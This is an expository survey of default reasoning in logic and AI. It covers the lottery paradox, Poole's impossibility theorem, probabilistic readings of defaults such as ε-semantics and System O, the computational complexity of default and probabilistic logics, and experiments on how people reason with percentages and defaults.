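In Reiter's logic, we can represent the lottery with the fact that exactly one ticket wins and one default for each ticket, ⊤ : ¬wins(i) / ¬wins(i). The resulting theory has 1,000 extensions, each with a different winner. A sceptical reasoner therefore can't conclude that ticket 1 loses, even though it very probably does. No one has to write such defaults about tickets, but ordinary defaults about animals can have the same structure.

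Neufeld and Poole describe a country where every animal is an emu, a kangaroo, a platypus or a dingo. Emus are exceptional because they don't fly, kangaroos because of their marsupial birth and platypuses because they lay eggs, while dingoes have no exceptional trait. If a reasoner knows only that an animal is from this country and assumes that it is normal in every respect, the reasoner will rule out the first three kinds and conclude that it is a dingo, even though none of the rules is about dingoes.

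If every kind in a class is exceptional in some way, a sceptical reasoner loses even the ordinary conclusions about its members. Poole, in *What the Lottery Paradox Tells Us About Default Reasoning*, gives a list of birds that includes emus and penguins, which don't fly, hummingbirds, which are an unusual size, sandpipers, which nest on the ground, albatrosses, which are exceptional in some other way, and canaries. If Tweety is a bird and is normal in all these respects, Tweety must be a canary. When someone adds that canaries are unusually bright, Tweety can't be normal in every respect, and each extension has to omit one of the defaults. One extension omits "birds fly", so a sceptical reasoner no longer concludes that Tweety flies, even though the added fact is only about colour.

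Poole found the problem while using Theorist, an actual reasoning program, and expected it to be normal in large knowledge bases. The presumption of innocence also produces it. If everyone is presumed innocent but we know that somebody committed the crime, a sceptic can't conclude that Judge Jones is innocent, only that Judge Jones or Jack the Ripper is.

We might try to escape by concluding that Tweety flies without concluding that Tweety isn't an emu. Reiter's logic allows this with defaults that mention the exception only in the justification:

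⊤ : leftUsable ∧ ¬leftBroken / leftUsable

⊤ : rightUsable ∧ ¬rightBroken / rightUsable

Suppose we remember that Matt has a broken arm but not which one. Each default's justification is consistent with what we remember, so both defaults apply, and we conclude that both of Matt's arms are usable. Poole regarded this as clearly a bug. Each default assumes something about one arm, and the two assumptions together contradict what we know. But neither assumption enters the extension, so the reasoner never checks whether they are consistent with each other.

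Poole then proved that no system can have all of the following properties:

- One-step defaults: if "p's are normally q's" is a default and we know only that something is a p, we conclude that it is a q.
- Conjunction: if we conclude two statements, we conclude both together.
- Expressiveness: we may state that every p belongs to one of several kinds, and may add any defaults that don't directly conflict.
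- Safety: we never conclude anything known to be false.

The proof uses the lottery example again. Suppose every p is of kind 1, 2, … or n, and p's are normally not of kind 1, normally not of kind 2, and so on. For any given p, one-step defaults rule out each kind separately. Conjoining these conclusions rules out every kind, which is known to be false because every p is of at least one kind.

| Property given up | Approaches that give it up |
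|---|---|
| One-step defaults | accepting only what every extension contains; circumscription |
| Conjunction | accepting what any one extension contains; many probabilistic systems |
| Expressiveness | inheritance networks; ε-semantics |
| Safety | none that Poole knew of |

Poole favoured giving up conjunction. A reasoner would then compare the arguments for and against each statement separately and prefer the more direct one. The argument that Tweety flies because birds fly is short, while the argument against it has to rule out every other kind of bird first. Changing the logic can't help unless the change gives up one of these properties. Doerpmund (1997) found in *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* that John Pollock's theory, which compares arguments instead of building extensions, fails on the lottery for the same reason.

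### Why emus have to be rare

ε-semantics appears in the third row because it treats Poole's rules as inconsistent. To see why, suppose that all emus are birds, that birds fly with probability at least 1 − ε, and that emus fly with probability at most ε. The flightless emus are among the flightless birds, so

P(¬flies | emu) × P(emu | bird) ≤ P(¬flies | bird) ≤ ε

The first factor is at least 1 − ε, which gives

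P(emu | bird) ≤ ε / (1 − ε)

If ε is 0.01, emus make up at most about 1% of birds, and their share approaches zero as ε does. Since all emus are birds, they are at least as rare among all animals.

This does no harm for emus, which really are rare among birds. But suppose the same argument limits emus, kangaroos and platypuses to 1% of the animals each. Dingoes must then make up at least 97%. If dingoes are also exceptional, the four shares can add up to at most 4% instead of 100%. No population fits the rules, and the test for consistency in System Z would reject them. The test can reveal mistakes that default logic would not, but it can also reject rules that contain no mistake. For example, four equally common kinds of animal can each have a peculiarity that the other 75% of animals lack. "Most animals here don't lay eggs" is then true and useful, but ε-semantics can't represent it alongside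 the other three rules.

### Thresholds and chains

A fixed acceptance threshold allows such rules but doesn't support chains of inference. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's vegan example, 3/4 of vegans are environmentalists and 2/3 of those avoid palm oil, but perhaps only half of all vegans avoid it. If the proportion must exceed a threshold of 1/2, we would accept both steps but not the conclusion.

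The first step here leaves out a quarter of the vegans, and nothing is known about them. In general, if each step has probability t given everything concluded so far, the guaranteed probability after k steps is tᵏ. When t is 0.9, this falls below 1/2 at the seventh step. A higher threshold only postpones the problem, because t² is less than t for every threshold t below 1.

In that example, the second rule is about vegan environmentalists. If it were about environmentalists in general, even two steps would guarantee nothing, since vegans might be a small and unusual minority of them. Neufeld and Poole point out that this is why a threshold system that Fahiem Bacchus proposed allows only one defeasible inference.

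### Adding up the uncertainty

Ernest Adams, who proposed the probabilistic reading of conditionals, also worked out how much a valid argument can lose. Let the uncertainty of a statement be 1 minus its probability. Then

the uncertainty of a valid conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises.

If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise must be false. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so the probability that the conclusion is false is never more than the sum of the premises' probabilities of being false.

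With ten premises at 0.95, each has an uncertainty of 0.05, so the conclusion has an uncertainty of at most 0.5 and a probability of at least 0.5. The actual figure depends on how the errors are related. For the conjunction of the ten premises, the possibilities include these:

| Relation between the errors | Probability that all ten premises are true |
|---|---|
| no two premises are ever false together | 0.50 |
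| the errors are independent | 0.60 |
| all ten premises are false together or not at all | 0.95 |

The lottery is an extreme case of the first row. Only one ticket can win, so no two of the statements "this ticket loses" can both be false. With 1,000 tickets, the uncertainties add up to 1 and the conjunction has probability 0.

Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, uses the bound to defend a limited use of conjunction. Makinson calls the rule "lossy", by analogy with image compression, which loses a little detail each time but leaves a usable image if the original was sharp and the rounds are few. For example, to guarantee a probability of 0.95 for a conclusion drawn from ten premises, each premise needs a probability of 0.995. The rules "or", cut and cautious monotony lose no more than conjunction does. Adding a condition to a rule is far more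 dangerous, because a single step can lose all of the conclusion's probability, as when "birds fly" becomes "birds that are penguins fly".

Makinson also suggests tolerating inconsistent beliefs when the smallest group of them that contradicts itself is large and repairing the inconsistency would take too much work. Both conditions hold for a long book that its author has already checked several times, but neither holds for two witnesses who contradict each other about one fact.

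### Two classes of students

Reasoning by cases looks safer than conjunction. If emus normally run and ostriches normally run, an animal that is one or the other should normally run. This conclusion does not follow in Reiter's logic when the rules have prerequisites, as in emu : runs / runs, because "emu or ostrich" establishes neither prerequisite. Poole considered this a defect and avoided it by putting the whole conditional into the default, as in ⊤ : (emu → runs) / (emu → runs). Neufeld and Horton (2013), in *Conditioning on disjunctive knowledge*, argued that Reiter's version is sometimes right.

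Their example has eight students and two classes. The same three science students take both classes, and each class also has two arts students who don't take the other. One more science student takes neither class.

| Group | Science students | All students | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| first class | 3 | 5 | 3/5 |
| second class | 3 | 5 | 3/5 |
| either class | 3 | 7 | 3/7 |
| everyone | 4 | 8 | 1/2 |

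Most students in each class study science. Learning that someone is in the first class raises the probability that they study science from 1/2 to 3/5, and so does learning that they are in the second. Learning only that they are in at least one of the classes lowers it from 1/2 to 3/7. This is because the same three science students are in both classes, so they count towards each class's proportion but only once when the classes are combined.

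Our conclusion about a student therefore depends on how we met them. If we walk into one of the two classrooms without knowing which and meet a student there, the probability that they are a science student is 3/5. If the two classes form a single group and we meet one of its members at random, the probability is 3/7. Neither the phrase "a typical student from these classes" nor a default rule distinguishes these situations.

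This can't happen with emus and ostriches, because no animal is both, so the share of runners in the combined group lies between the shares in the two groups. But two categories in a knowledge base may well overlap, and then the combined share can be lower than both. Wheeler gives a case with higher numbers. Nine good apples are both Jonathans and from Ohio, one rotten apple is a Jonathan from elsewhere, and one rotten apple is from Ohio but isn't a Jonathan. Of the Jonathans, 90% are good, and so are 90% of the Ohio apples, but only 9 of the 11 apples are good, or about 82%.

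Neufeld and Horton connect their example with Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found in separate groups can reverse when we combine them. In Wheeler's illustration, a university tells its departments to favour women when hiring.

| Department | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Sociology | 6 of 8 (75%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Both | 7 of 13 (54%) | 6 of 13 (46%) |

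Each department hires a larger share of the women than of the men, but the university as a whole hires a larger share of the men, because most women applied to mathematics, where few applicants of either sex succeed. The reversal arises because men and women are spread differently over the two departments, which don't overlap, whereas double counting distorts the comparison in the student example. In both cases, the comparison holds for each part but not for the whole, so a rule that infers the whole from the parts is unsound for ordinary frequencies.

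### What the student example does not refute

Neufeld and Horton extended the example to any threshold below 1. Suppose k science students attend all n classes, and each class also has one arts student who attends no other. Science students then make up k/(k + 1) of each class but only k/(k + n) of all the students. With 99 science students, every class is 99% science, but science students make up only half of all the students if there are 99 classes, and only 1% if there are 9,801.

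They concluded that a counterexample exists however high a probability we require of a default. That is true for any fixed probability below 1, but it doesn't refute ε-semantics, which fixes the set of rules and takes the limit as their probabilities approach 1. Their construction fixes the probability first and then adds as many classes as it needs. If we instead keep the number of classes at 99 and make the rules more reliable, the effect disappears. With 9,999 science students, each class is 99.99% science and the combined group is about 99% science. More generally, Adams's bound shows that if n rules each fail with probability at most ε, the uncertainty of the combined conclusion is at most nε, which tends to 0 with ε when n is fixed.

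The example still matters to anyone who applies the rules of System P to real data, where the data determine ε and n grows as people add defaults. The rules remain a good approximation while nε is small, so if each default has exceptions in 1% of cases, they can support arguments from five premises but not from a hundred.

### Rules that hold at every threshold

Philosophers have therefore looked for an account of acceptance that works with ordinary probabilities. Building on a proposal that James Hawthorne made in 1996, Hawthorne and Makinson asked which rules of inference hold at every acceptance threshold. Makinson's paper describes their system, called O. It keeps the rules of System P that need only one premise and restricts the others:

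| Rule of System P | Restriction in system O |
|---|---|
| And: from A ⇒ B and A ⇒ C to A ⇒ B ∧ C | B or C must be certain given A |
| Or: from A ⇒ C and B ⇒ C to A ∨ B ⇒ C | A and B must exclude each other |
| Cautious monotony: from A ⇒ B and A ⇒ C to A ∧ C ⇒ B | A ⇒ B ∧ C must already hold |

These restrictions block the inferences in the lottery, apples and two-classes examples. Hawthorne and Makinson conjectured that system O contained every rule with finitely many premises that holds at all thresholds. Jeff Paris and Richard Simmonds disproved this in 2009 by finding infinitely many such rules outside it. One of the simplest applies to three mutually exclusive conditions. If C normally holds given "the first or the second", given "the first or the third" and given "the second or the third", then C normally holds given "the first, the second or the third". If we add up the cases in the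 three premises, we count each condition exactly twice, so the overall share of cases with C can't be below the threshold.

System O never leads from acceptable premises to an unacceptable conclusion, but it allows very little reasoning. Someone who accepts that a bird flies and that it lays eggs, each on good but imperfect evidence, can't conclude that it does both without checking how probable that is.

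### Letting acceptance depend on the question

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* describes a trend towards linking logic and probability instead of merging them. Two of the proposals it lists still allow accepted claims to be conjoined, but change the conditions for accepting a claim.

In Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory, a statement X is stable if it would remain more probable than not after any new information consistent with it. The hardest test is information that rules out all but one of the situations in X and none of those outside it. So unless X is already certain, it is stable exactly when each situation in it is more probable than all the situations outside it together. The reasoner picks a stable X and believes whatever follows from it. These beliefs are consistent and can be freely combined because they all follow from the same statement.

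These beliefs also satisfy a probability threshold. A statement that doesn't follow from X is false in some situation in X, and that situation is more probable than everything outside X, so the statement is less probable than X. The beliefs are therefore exactly the statements at least as probable as X. Unlike Kyburg's threshold, this one can't be chosen in advance, because the possible values depend on the probability distribution. In a lottery with 1,000 equally likely winners, X is unstable if it excludes even one ticket's winning, so the reasoner believes only that some ticket will win. If the only question is whether ticket 1 will win, there are two situations, losing with probability 0.999 and winning with probability 0.001, and the reasoner believes that the ticket will lose.

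*A geo-logical solution to the lottery paradox, with applications to conditional logic* (Lin and Kelly 2012) defends rules that compare the probabilities of the possible answers to a question. The reasoner rejects an answer if the most probable answer is more than, say, ten times as probable, and accepts that one of the remaining answers is true. In the lottery, all the answers are equally probable, so the reasoner rejects none. New information eliminates some answers but leaves the probability ratios between the others unchanged, so the same comparison determines what to believe afterwards. Lin and Kelly proved that the resulting conditionals obey exactly Adams's logic, and so all the rules of System P.

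This preserves reasoning by cases, but an accepted statement can be improbable. In the version with 99 science students and 9,801 classes, suppose the question is which classes a student attends and which subject they study. The answer "all the classes, and science" covers 99 students, and every other answer covers one. In each class, the reasoner accepts that a student studies science. By the rule "or", the reasoner must accept the same about the combined group, where the science answer leads each of the 9,801 others by 99 to 1, but only 1% of the students study science.

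The three approaches also differ on exactly which of the ten typical features the bird in the earlier example has, where each feature is present independently with probability 0.9.

| Account | Strongest beliefs about the bird | Probability that they are all true |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.85 | it has each feature, taken singly | 0.35 |
| Leitgeb's stability theory | it has at least one of the ten | almost 1 |
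| Lin and Kelly, ratio of 8 | it has all ten | 0.35 |
| Lin and Kelly, ratio of 10 | it has at least nine | 0.74 |

With a fixed threshold, the reasoner believes each of the ten statements but can't believe even two of them together, since their joint probability is only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Stability allows the reasoner to rule out only one situation, a bird with none of the features, because any larger group of excluded situations would be more probable than some situation that remains. The reasoner can then believe only that the bird has at least one of the features, which is a very weak belief about a typical bird. If the reasoner considers only whether the bird flies, the probabilities are 0.9 that it does and 0.1 that it doesn't, and stability permits the belief that it flies. Lin and Kelly's rule permits this belief if the required ratio is 8 but not if it is 10, since the odds are 9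 to 1.

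## What each remedy costs to compute

Refusing to choose among extensions saves no computation, since a sceptical reasoner still has to check that no extension lacks the conclusion. When priorities or scores single out one extension, some methods let a program build that extension and ignore the rest, but others need more computation to choose it than plain default logic does.

### Priorities that save work and priorities that add it

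In Brewka's early system and in Baader and Hollunder's, a reasoner repeatedly applies the highest-ranked applicable default. If the ranking is total, meaning no two defaults tie, there is always exactly one default to apply next. Rintanen showed that a total ranking lowers the problem's complexity by one level, to Δp2. With 100 defaults, a program needs at most about 30,000 solver calls and no guessing. If the formulas are also simple enough for fast consistency checks, the procedure takes polynomial time.

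The reduction in computation disappears when the ranking is partial, because Brewka's method then considers every way of completing it. Ten unranked defaults can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. An empty ranking reduces the method to Reiter's logic, so the general problem is at least as hard as before. Rintanen proved that it is no harder, since sceptical reasoning remains Πp2-complete in both systems.

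Rintanen's own proposal compares finished extensions. The better of two extensions is the one that applies the highest-ranked default on which they differ. In the puzzle of the three officers, this lexicographic method selects the extension in which the window is open, as the colonel ordered. To find the best extension under a total ranking, a program goes down the list and checks whether some extension applies each default together with all those accepted so far. Each check is as hard as credulous reasoning.

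The program can't avoid such questions, as a small construction shows. Suppose we add the default φ : k / k at the top of the ranking of a theory with only normal defaults, where φ is any formula and k is a new letter. The best extension then contains k exactly when some extension of the original theory contains φ. When a high-ranked default has a prerequisite that is not yet known, the program must search for lower-ranked defaults that would supply it. The step-by-step systems need less computation because they don't look ahead in this way, which is also why they fail to follow the colonel's order.

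Lexicographic reasoning with a total ranking is Δp3-complete, where Δp3 is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a solver for Σp2 questions. With a partial ranking, it is at least as hard and lies in Πp3, one level above Πp2. Rintanen left the exact complexity of the partial-ranking case open.

A partial ranking can even make sceptical reasoning hard for the two-letter rules p : q / q and p : ¬q / ¬q, which are otherwise easy when the facts are literals. Take two such defaults for each letter p, with a new letter p′:

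⊤ : p′ / p′

p : ¬p′ / ¬p′

Without priorities, an extension may contain both p and p′. If the second default outranks the first, and the defaults that determine whether p is true outrank both, p′ is true exactly when p is not. The ranking lets a rule depend on the absence of p, which the rules alone could not express. Rintanen used this to encode satisfiability, which shows that sceptical reasoning with priorities is coNP-hard in all three systems.

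Ranking helps most when defaults are normal and have no prerequisites. Given a total order, a program can go down the list and add each conclusion that is consistent with what it has already accepted, so 100 defaults need 100 consistency checks. This takes polynomial time when the facts are Horn clauses, whereas sceptical reasoning in the same theories without a ranking is coNP-hard.

### The cost of a best score

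PRIMO chooses the labelling with the lowest total cost, a problem that Bonissone and colleagues translated into weighted satisfiability. Checking the cost of a truth assignment is easy, so deciding whether some assignment has a cost of at most t is in NP. A program can find the lowest cost by binary search on t. If the total cost is a whole number up to a million, 20 solver calls are enough, and one more determines whether a given conclusion holds in every lowest-cost assignment. Deciding whether the conclusion holds is therefore in Δp2.

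In general it is no easier than that. Rintanen cites a theorem by Mark Krentel, one case of which covers the satisfying assignment that ranks first when we prefer to make the first letter true, then the second, and so on. Deciding whether a given letter is true in that assignment is Δp2-complete. Weights can express the same preference. With four letters, penalties of 8, 4, 2 and 1 for making them false make each letter outweigh all the later ones combined.

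PRIMO's Δp2 complexity is lower than the Πp2 of sceptical default logic because its rules connect single statements, not arbitrary formulas. Even without scores, default reasoning with such simple rules is only NP-complete or coNP-complete. The scores do not reduce the complexity, since finding the best labelling is, if anything, harder than finding any labelling at all.

### A list of satisfiability tests

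System P and System Z avoid the search through extensions. Testing whether a set of rules tolerates another rule takes one solver call. The first round of ranking n rules needs at most n calls, the second at most n − 1, and so on, for a total of at most n(n + 1)/2 calls, or 5,050 for 100 rules.

To decide whether B follows from A in System Z, the program finds the lowest rank r at which A is compatible with obeying every rule ranked r or higher. It concludes B if "A and not B" is incompatible with obeying those rules. With binary search for r, this takes about eight compatibility tests even when there are 100 ranks.

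The ranking depends only on the rules, so a program can compute it once and reuse it for any facts about Tweety or Nixon, which it can't do with a stored extension. The program can also safely store derived rules, because *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* proves that adding a rule from the rational closure to the rule base leaves the closure unchanged.

System P needs a new consistency test for each question A ⇒ B, with A ⇒ ¬B added to the rules. If the enlarged set is consistent, A ⇒ B does not follow, and this has a short proof consisting of a ranking of the rules and, for each rule, one situation that shows it is tolerated. Reasoning in System P is therefore in coNP, and it is coNP-complete because, with no rules, A ⇒ B follows exactly when A logically implies B. So System P, the more cautious of the two logics, is no harder than classical entailment, and System Z needs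 only a moderate number of solver calls.

When the rules are Horn clauses, as the penguin rules are, checking satisfiability takes polynomial time, and so does reasoning in both systems. *New Tractable Cases in Default Reasoning from Conditional Knowledge Bases*, by Eiter and Lukasiewicz, extends this result to q-Horn rules, which allow a limited use of "or".

### Paying to avoid the drowning problem

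The refinements of System Z lose this advantage. In the earlier party example, Frank never attends with Anne or with Phil. Lexicographic closure and maximum entropy both require finding the guest list with the fewest absences. With 100 guests and an arbitrary list of feuding pairs, this means finding the largest group with no feuding pair, which is an NP-hard problem. Restricting the rules to Horn form does not help, because every clause, such as "not both Frank and Anne", is already a Horn clause.

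System Z does no such search, because all the remaining guest lists tie and it draws no conclusion about Frank. The counting that lets the refinements infer that penguins have wings also makes them take a lot of computation.

In *Default Reasoning from Conditional Knowledge Bases* (2000), Eiter and Lukasiewicz found that the more sophisticated methods, including maximum entropy, remain intractable in all the Horn fragments they examined. They did find a narrower class, "feedback-free" Horn rules, for which maximum entropy and lexicographic closure take polynomial time.

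### Why counting is harder than finding

Probabilities introduce a different kind of task. Suppose each of the three guests tosses a fair coin to decide whether to come. Of the eight possible guest lists, four leave Frank out and one contains Frank alone, so the probability that no feuding pair meets is 5/8.

For a party of any size, finding one guest list without a feud is trivial, because the empty list will do. Finding the largest such list is NP-hard. Computing the probability of a peaceful evening requires counting all the lists without a feud, which is complete for #P, the class of problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has. A single list proves that a peaceful list exists, but there may be more than 10²⁰ others, and no one knows a short proof that a count of that size is exactly right.

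Popescu and Wallner describe the same gap in argumentation. There, each argument and each attack between arguments is present with some probability, and a scenario specifies which ones are present. A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a given set of arguments is a complete extension (a set that defends itself and includes everything it defends) in at least one scenario, but counting the scenarios in which it is one is #P-complete. Counting the scenarios that have some extension containing a given argument is harder still, because each scenario requires its own search. This count remains #P-complete even when the attacks contain no cycles, so that no scenario has more than one extension.

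### Bayesian networks

Ordinary probability would be infeasible for large problems if a program had to store the probability of every situation, since 100 yes-or-no variables give 2¹⁰⁰ situations. A Bayesian network stores only the probability of each variable given its direct causes, and multiplies these to get the probability of a situation. If none of the 100 variables has more than three direct causes, 800 numbers are enough.

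A compact network can still be hard to query. A network can represent the variables of a formula as fair coin flips and compute the formula's truth value from them. The probability that the formula is true is then the fraction of assignments that satisfy it. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. Deciding whether a probability exceeds a given threshold is complete for PP, the yes-or-no counterpart of #P. *On the Semantics and Complexity of Probabilistic Logic Programs* (Cozman and Mauá, 2017) traces this result to Dan Roth.

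In 1991 Seinosuke Toda proved that a machine that could solve any PP problem in one step could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy in polynomial time, including reasoning in all the default logics above. Replacing defaults with probabilities therefore makes the worst-case computation no easier, and theorists expect it to be harder.

Accepting an approximate answer helps only sometimes. If there is no evidence, a program can estimate an event's probability by simulating the network 10,000 times and counting how often the event occurs. The standard error is at most 0.005, however large the network is. If there is evidence, the program must discard every simulation that contradicts it, and almost none may remain when the evidence is improbable.

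Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that this difficulty is unavoidable in general, because even estimating a conditional probability with an error below 1/2 is NP-hard. A program that could always make such estimates could be used to find a satisfying assignment for any satisfiable formula φ. We first estimate the probability that the first letter of φ is true, given that φ is true. If the estimate is 1/2 or more, the real probability is above 0, so some satisfying assignment makes the letter true. Otherwise the real probability is below 1, so some satisfying assignment makes it false. We fix the letter at that value and repeat with the next one, which gives a satisfying assignment after one estimate per letter.

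Networks with bounded treewidth allow exact inference in polynomial time. Cozman and Mauá also describe a medical network in which independent diseases can each cause various findings. If all the observed findings are negative, inference is fast, because each disease must have failed to cause them and can be treated separately. A positive finding means that at least one disease caused it, so the diseases can no longer be treated separately, and no algorithm is guaranteed to run in polynomial time unless P = NP.

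### Rules and probabilities together

In probabilistic answer set programming, the two sources of difficulty can combine. Cozman and Mauá showed that if no loop of rules passes through "not", each outcome has one stable model and inference is PP-complete, as in Bayesian networks. With such loops, computing a lower probability also requires a sceptical test for each outcome, and the problem becomes complete for PP with access to a satisfiability solver.

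Their proof resembles the one for default logic, except that fair coins, rather than conflicting defaults, set the letters in X. Pairs of rules with "not" leave each letter in Y open. The lower probability of φ is the share of settings of X that make φ true for every setting of Y. For the earlier formula (x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y), it is 1/2, because only one of the two settings of x makes the formula true for both values of y. Computing the lower probability under the credal semantics means counting such settings, whereas the default logic problem is to decide whether one exists.

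In *Reasoning with Restricted Statistical Statements in Probabilistic Answer Set Programming*, Azzolini and Hecher (2025) limited programs to probabilistic facts and statements such as "at least 40% of wooden marbles are red". The complexity was the same as for the full language. They also found that, for every fragment, finding the single most probable outcome in which a statement holds was in a lower complexity class than computing a probability.

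| Task | Restriction | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical default reasoning | none | Πp2-complete |
| Priorities, applied step by step | partial ranking | Πp2-complete |
| | total ranking | in Δp2 |
| Lexicographic priorities | partial ranking | Δp3-hard, in Πp3 |
| | total ranking | Δp3-complete |
| Weighted satisfiability | none | Δp2-complete |
| System P | none | coNP-complete |
| System Z | none | in Δp2 |
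| System P and System Z | Horn or q-Horn rules | polynomial time |
| Maximum entropy for defaults | Horn rules | intractable |
| | feedback-free Horn rules | polynomial time |
| Bayesian network, probability above a threshold | none | PP-complete |
| | bounded treewidth | polynomial time |
| Statistical statements, most probable outcome | none | Σp3-complete |
| | no "not" | Σp2-complete |
| | no "not" and no "or" | NP-complete |
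| Statistical statements, probability above a threshold | none | complete for PP with a Σp2 solver |
| | no "not" | complete for PP with a satisfiability solver |
| | no "not" and no "or" | PP-complete |

### Defaults that a database can handle

Restricting the language can make reasoning with defaults tractable. Description logics describe classes and the relations between their members, and DL-Lite is a family of them designed for querying large databases. *Tractable Reasoning and Conjunctive Query Answering for Defeasible DL-Lite under Rational Closure*, by Casini and Straccia (2026), adds defaults of the form "usually, an object in B is also in A" and interprets them by rational closure, which is equivalent to System Z. Their program rewrites a question into a set of ordinary database queries, which existing software can run.

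In DL-Lite with defaults, answering a fixed question under a fixed set of rules is provably in AC⁰ in the size of the data. AC⁰ lies well inside P and contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. DL-Lite without defaults has the same complexity, so adding them doesn't raise it.

In exchange, the language is less expressive. A rule's premise can mention birds, or things that have some parent, but not things that have a parent who is a bird. Rules cannot conclude "A or B". The conclusion of a default must be a single named class, so stating that penguins normally don't fly requires naming a class of flightless things and declaring that none of them flies.

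These limits also prevent the multiple extension problem. Suppose that witnesses are normally honest, that honest witnesses accuse only liars, and that Anna accuses Ben. Anna and Ben cannot both be normal witnesses, and there are two equally good ways to decide who is exceptional, so there are two extensions. DL-Lite cannot express this example because it can state that everyone who is accused is a liar, but not that everyone accused by an honest person is. Casini and Straccia proved that in their languages, unlike other description logics with rational closure, there is always exactly one extension.

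For a richer description logic, *On Rational Closure in Description Logics of Typicality* (2013) gives an exponential-time algorithm that compares assignments of ranks to the named individuals. Three ranks and 20 individuals give about 3.5 billion assignments. The restricted language avoids that search, but it still has the drowning problem.

### Large problems with a simple structure

The classes in the table describe the hardest cases, and a program can do much better when the connections in a problem are sparse. Popescu and Wallner tested a prototype that computes the probability that a given set of arguments is a complete extension. It works along a tree decomposition, so the amount of computation it needs depends mainly on treewidth. The prototype solved some instances with 750 arguments. If every argument in such an instance were uncertain, there would be at least 2⁷⁵⁰ scenarios, which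 is too many to list.

The prototype's success depended on the structure of the attacks, so the number of arguments alone does not predict difficulty well. The prototype also handles only the easier of the two tasks. It does not compute the probability that some extension contains a given argument, which someone would need to decide whether to believe a conclusion credulously.

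## How people and language models reason with defaults

People seem to draw default conclusions without effort, so it is puzzling that these conclusions are so hard to compute. Ford (2005), in *On Using Human Nonmonotonic Reasoning to Inform Artificial Systems*, argues that people jump to conclusions easily but reason rather badly when defaults conflict. Studying human reasoning also helps in evaluating default logics, because their designers have mostly judged them by their own intuitions about examples such as Tweety and Nixon. Experiments can show whether other people share those intuitions.

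### Percentages and the rules of System P

The psychologists Niki Pfeifer and Gernot Kleiter ran two series of four experiments in which they gave people premises with percentages and compared their answers with the range that probability theory allows. *Towards a Mental Probability Logic* (Pfeifer and Kleiter, 2005) describes a typical problem from the first series. In a party of tourists from Alsace, exactly 89% speak German and exactly 91% speak French, and people had to say what percentage speak both. They could answer with one figure or with a lower and an upper limit. Since 11% don't speak German and 9% don't speak French, at least 80% speak both, and at most 89% do. An answer is coherent if it lies within that range.

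Forty people solved 14 such problems, which test the "and" rule of System P, the rules that ε-semantics shares with several other readings of defaults. On average, 64% of them gave coherent answers. Errors at the lower limit were far more common than errors at the upper limit. This is unusual, because in the famous Linda problem about 80% of people make the upper-limit error of ranking "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller".

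*Nonmonotonicity and Human Probabilistic Reasoning* (Pfeifer and Kleiter, 2007) reports the second series, which had usable answers from 154 students in Salzburg. This series also included three inferences that classical logic allows but System P does not. The table adds the "and" rule from the first series.

| Inference | Example of the premises and question | Range that follows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
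| And | the tourists | 80–89% | 64% coherent |
| Cautious monotony | 89% of prom guests wear glasses and 91% a black suit; how many of those with glasses wear the suit? | 90–100% | 52% coherent |
| Cut | 89% of cars in a car park are blue, and 91% of the blue cars there have grey tyre caps; how many cars there have them? | 81–92% | 55% coherent; 66% with a clearer story |
| Right weakening | 89% of the cars are blue, and all blue cars have grey tyre caps | 89–100% | 87% coherent; 33 of 35 people with a clearer story |
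| Adding a condition (not in System P) | 91% of guests wear a black suit; how many of those with glasses do? | 0–100% | 27% gave roughly the whole range |
| Contraposition (not in System P) | 93% of red cars are in the car park; how many cars elsewhere are not red? | 0–100% | 35–60% gave roughly the whole range |
| Chaining (not in System P) | as for cut, but 91% of blue cars in general have grey tyre caps | 0–100% | 50–62% answered within the range for cut |

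Pfeifer and Kleiter compare the share of coherent answers with the 17% expected if answers fell evenly into six possible categories. That baseline is too low, because a person can get a perfect score without combining any probabilities. On cautious monotony, someone who ignores the glasses and repeats "91%" gives a coherent answer, and the same strategy works for any two percentages. Repeating the smaller figure for "and", the second for cut, and the first for right weakening is also always coherent.

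The difference between the two groups who answered the prom question is better evidence. People who weren't told how many guests wore glasses gave significantly wider ranges, which copying a single figure can't explain. But more than half of them gave the percentage in the premise as their upper limit, when the correct limit was 100%. Pfeifer and Kleiter think these people copied it. They may instead have estimated the share of all guests who wear both glasses and a suit, which does lie between 0% and 91%.

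In the chaining problem, people treated "the blue cars" as "the blue cars in the car park". Pfeifer and Kleiter explain this by conversational convention, since a speaker who has just mentioned a car park probably still means the cars in it. They tried to remove the ambiguity with a story that distinguished the skiers in one cable car from those in the whole resort, but people still chained the premises.

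These results are only limited evidence for choosing between logic and probability. Every rule of System P is valid in classical logic if "normally" is read as "always", so only the last three rows of the table can distinguish the two. People departed from classical logic in two of those rows and followed it in the third. When all the premises were at 100%, nearly everyone gave the answer that both System P and classical logic require. Agreement with System P is also not evidence for its probabilistic reading over one based on the most normal situations, because both give the same rules.

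The percentages also fixed in advance what "normally" meant. Pfeifer and Kleiter chose to do this because people understand such words differently, but the experiments therefore show how people combine percentages, not what they understand by "birds normally fly". Rui Da Silva Neves, Jean-François Bonnefon and Eric Raufaste avoided percentages and asked 88 psychology students to rate how possible various combinations were. Pfeifer and Kleiter report that the ratings agreed with most of the rules but not with left logical equivalence, on which 95% of people had been coherent in the first series. Results for the same rule also varied with its subject matter.

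### Zillos and penguins

Ford and David Billington posed problems in words about made-up species, so that nobody could answer from memory. They told 19 students that all zillos are small, that small plants usually grow in deserts, and that Garffi is a zillo. All 19 concluded that Garffi probably grows in a desert. When the first rule also had exceptions ("trendors are usually green animals"), 17 of 19 still drew the corresponding conclusion.

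System P supports neither inference, while default logic, System Z and the random-worlds method support both. People therefore go beyond System P, but the experiment can't show whether they do so by applying rules or by assuming that unmentioned differences leave the probabilities unchanged.

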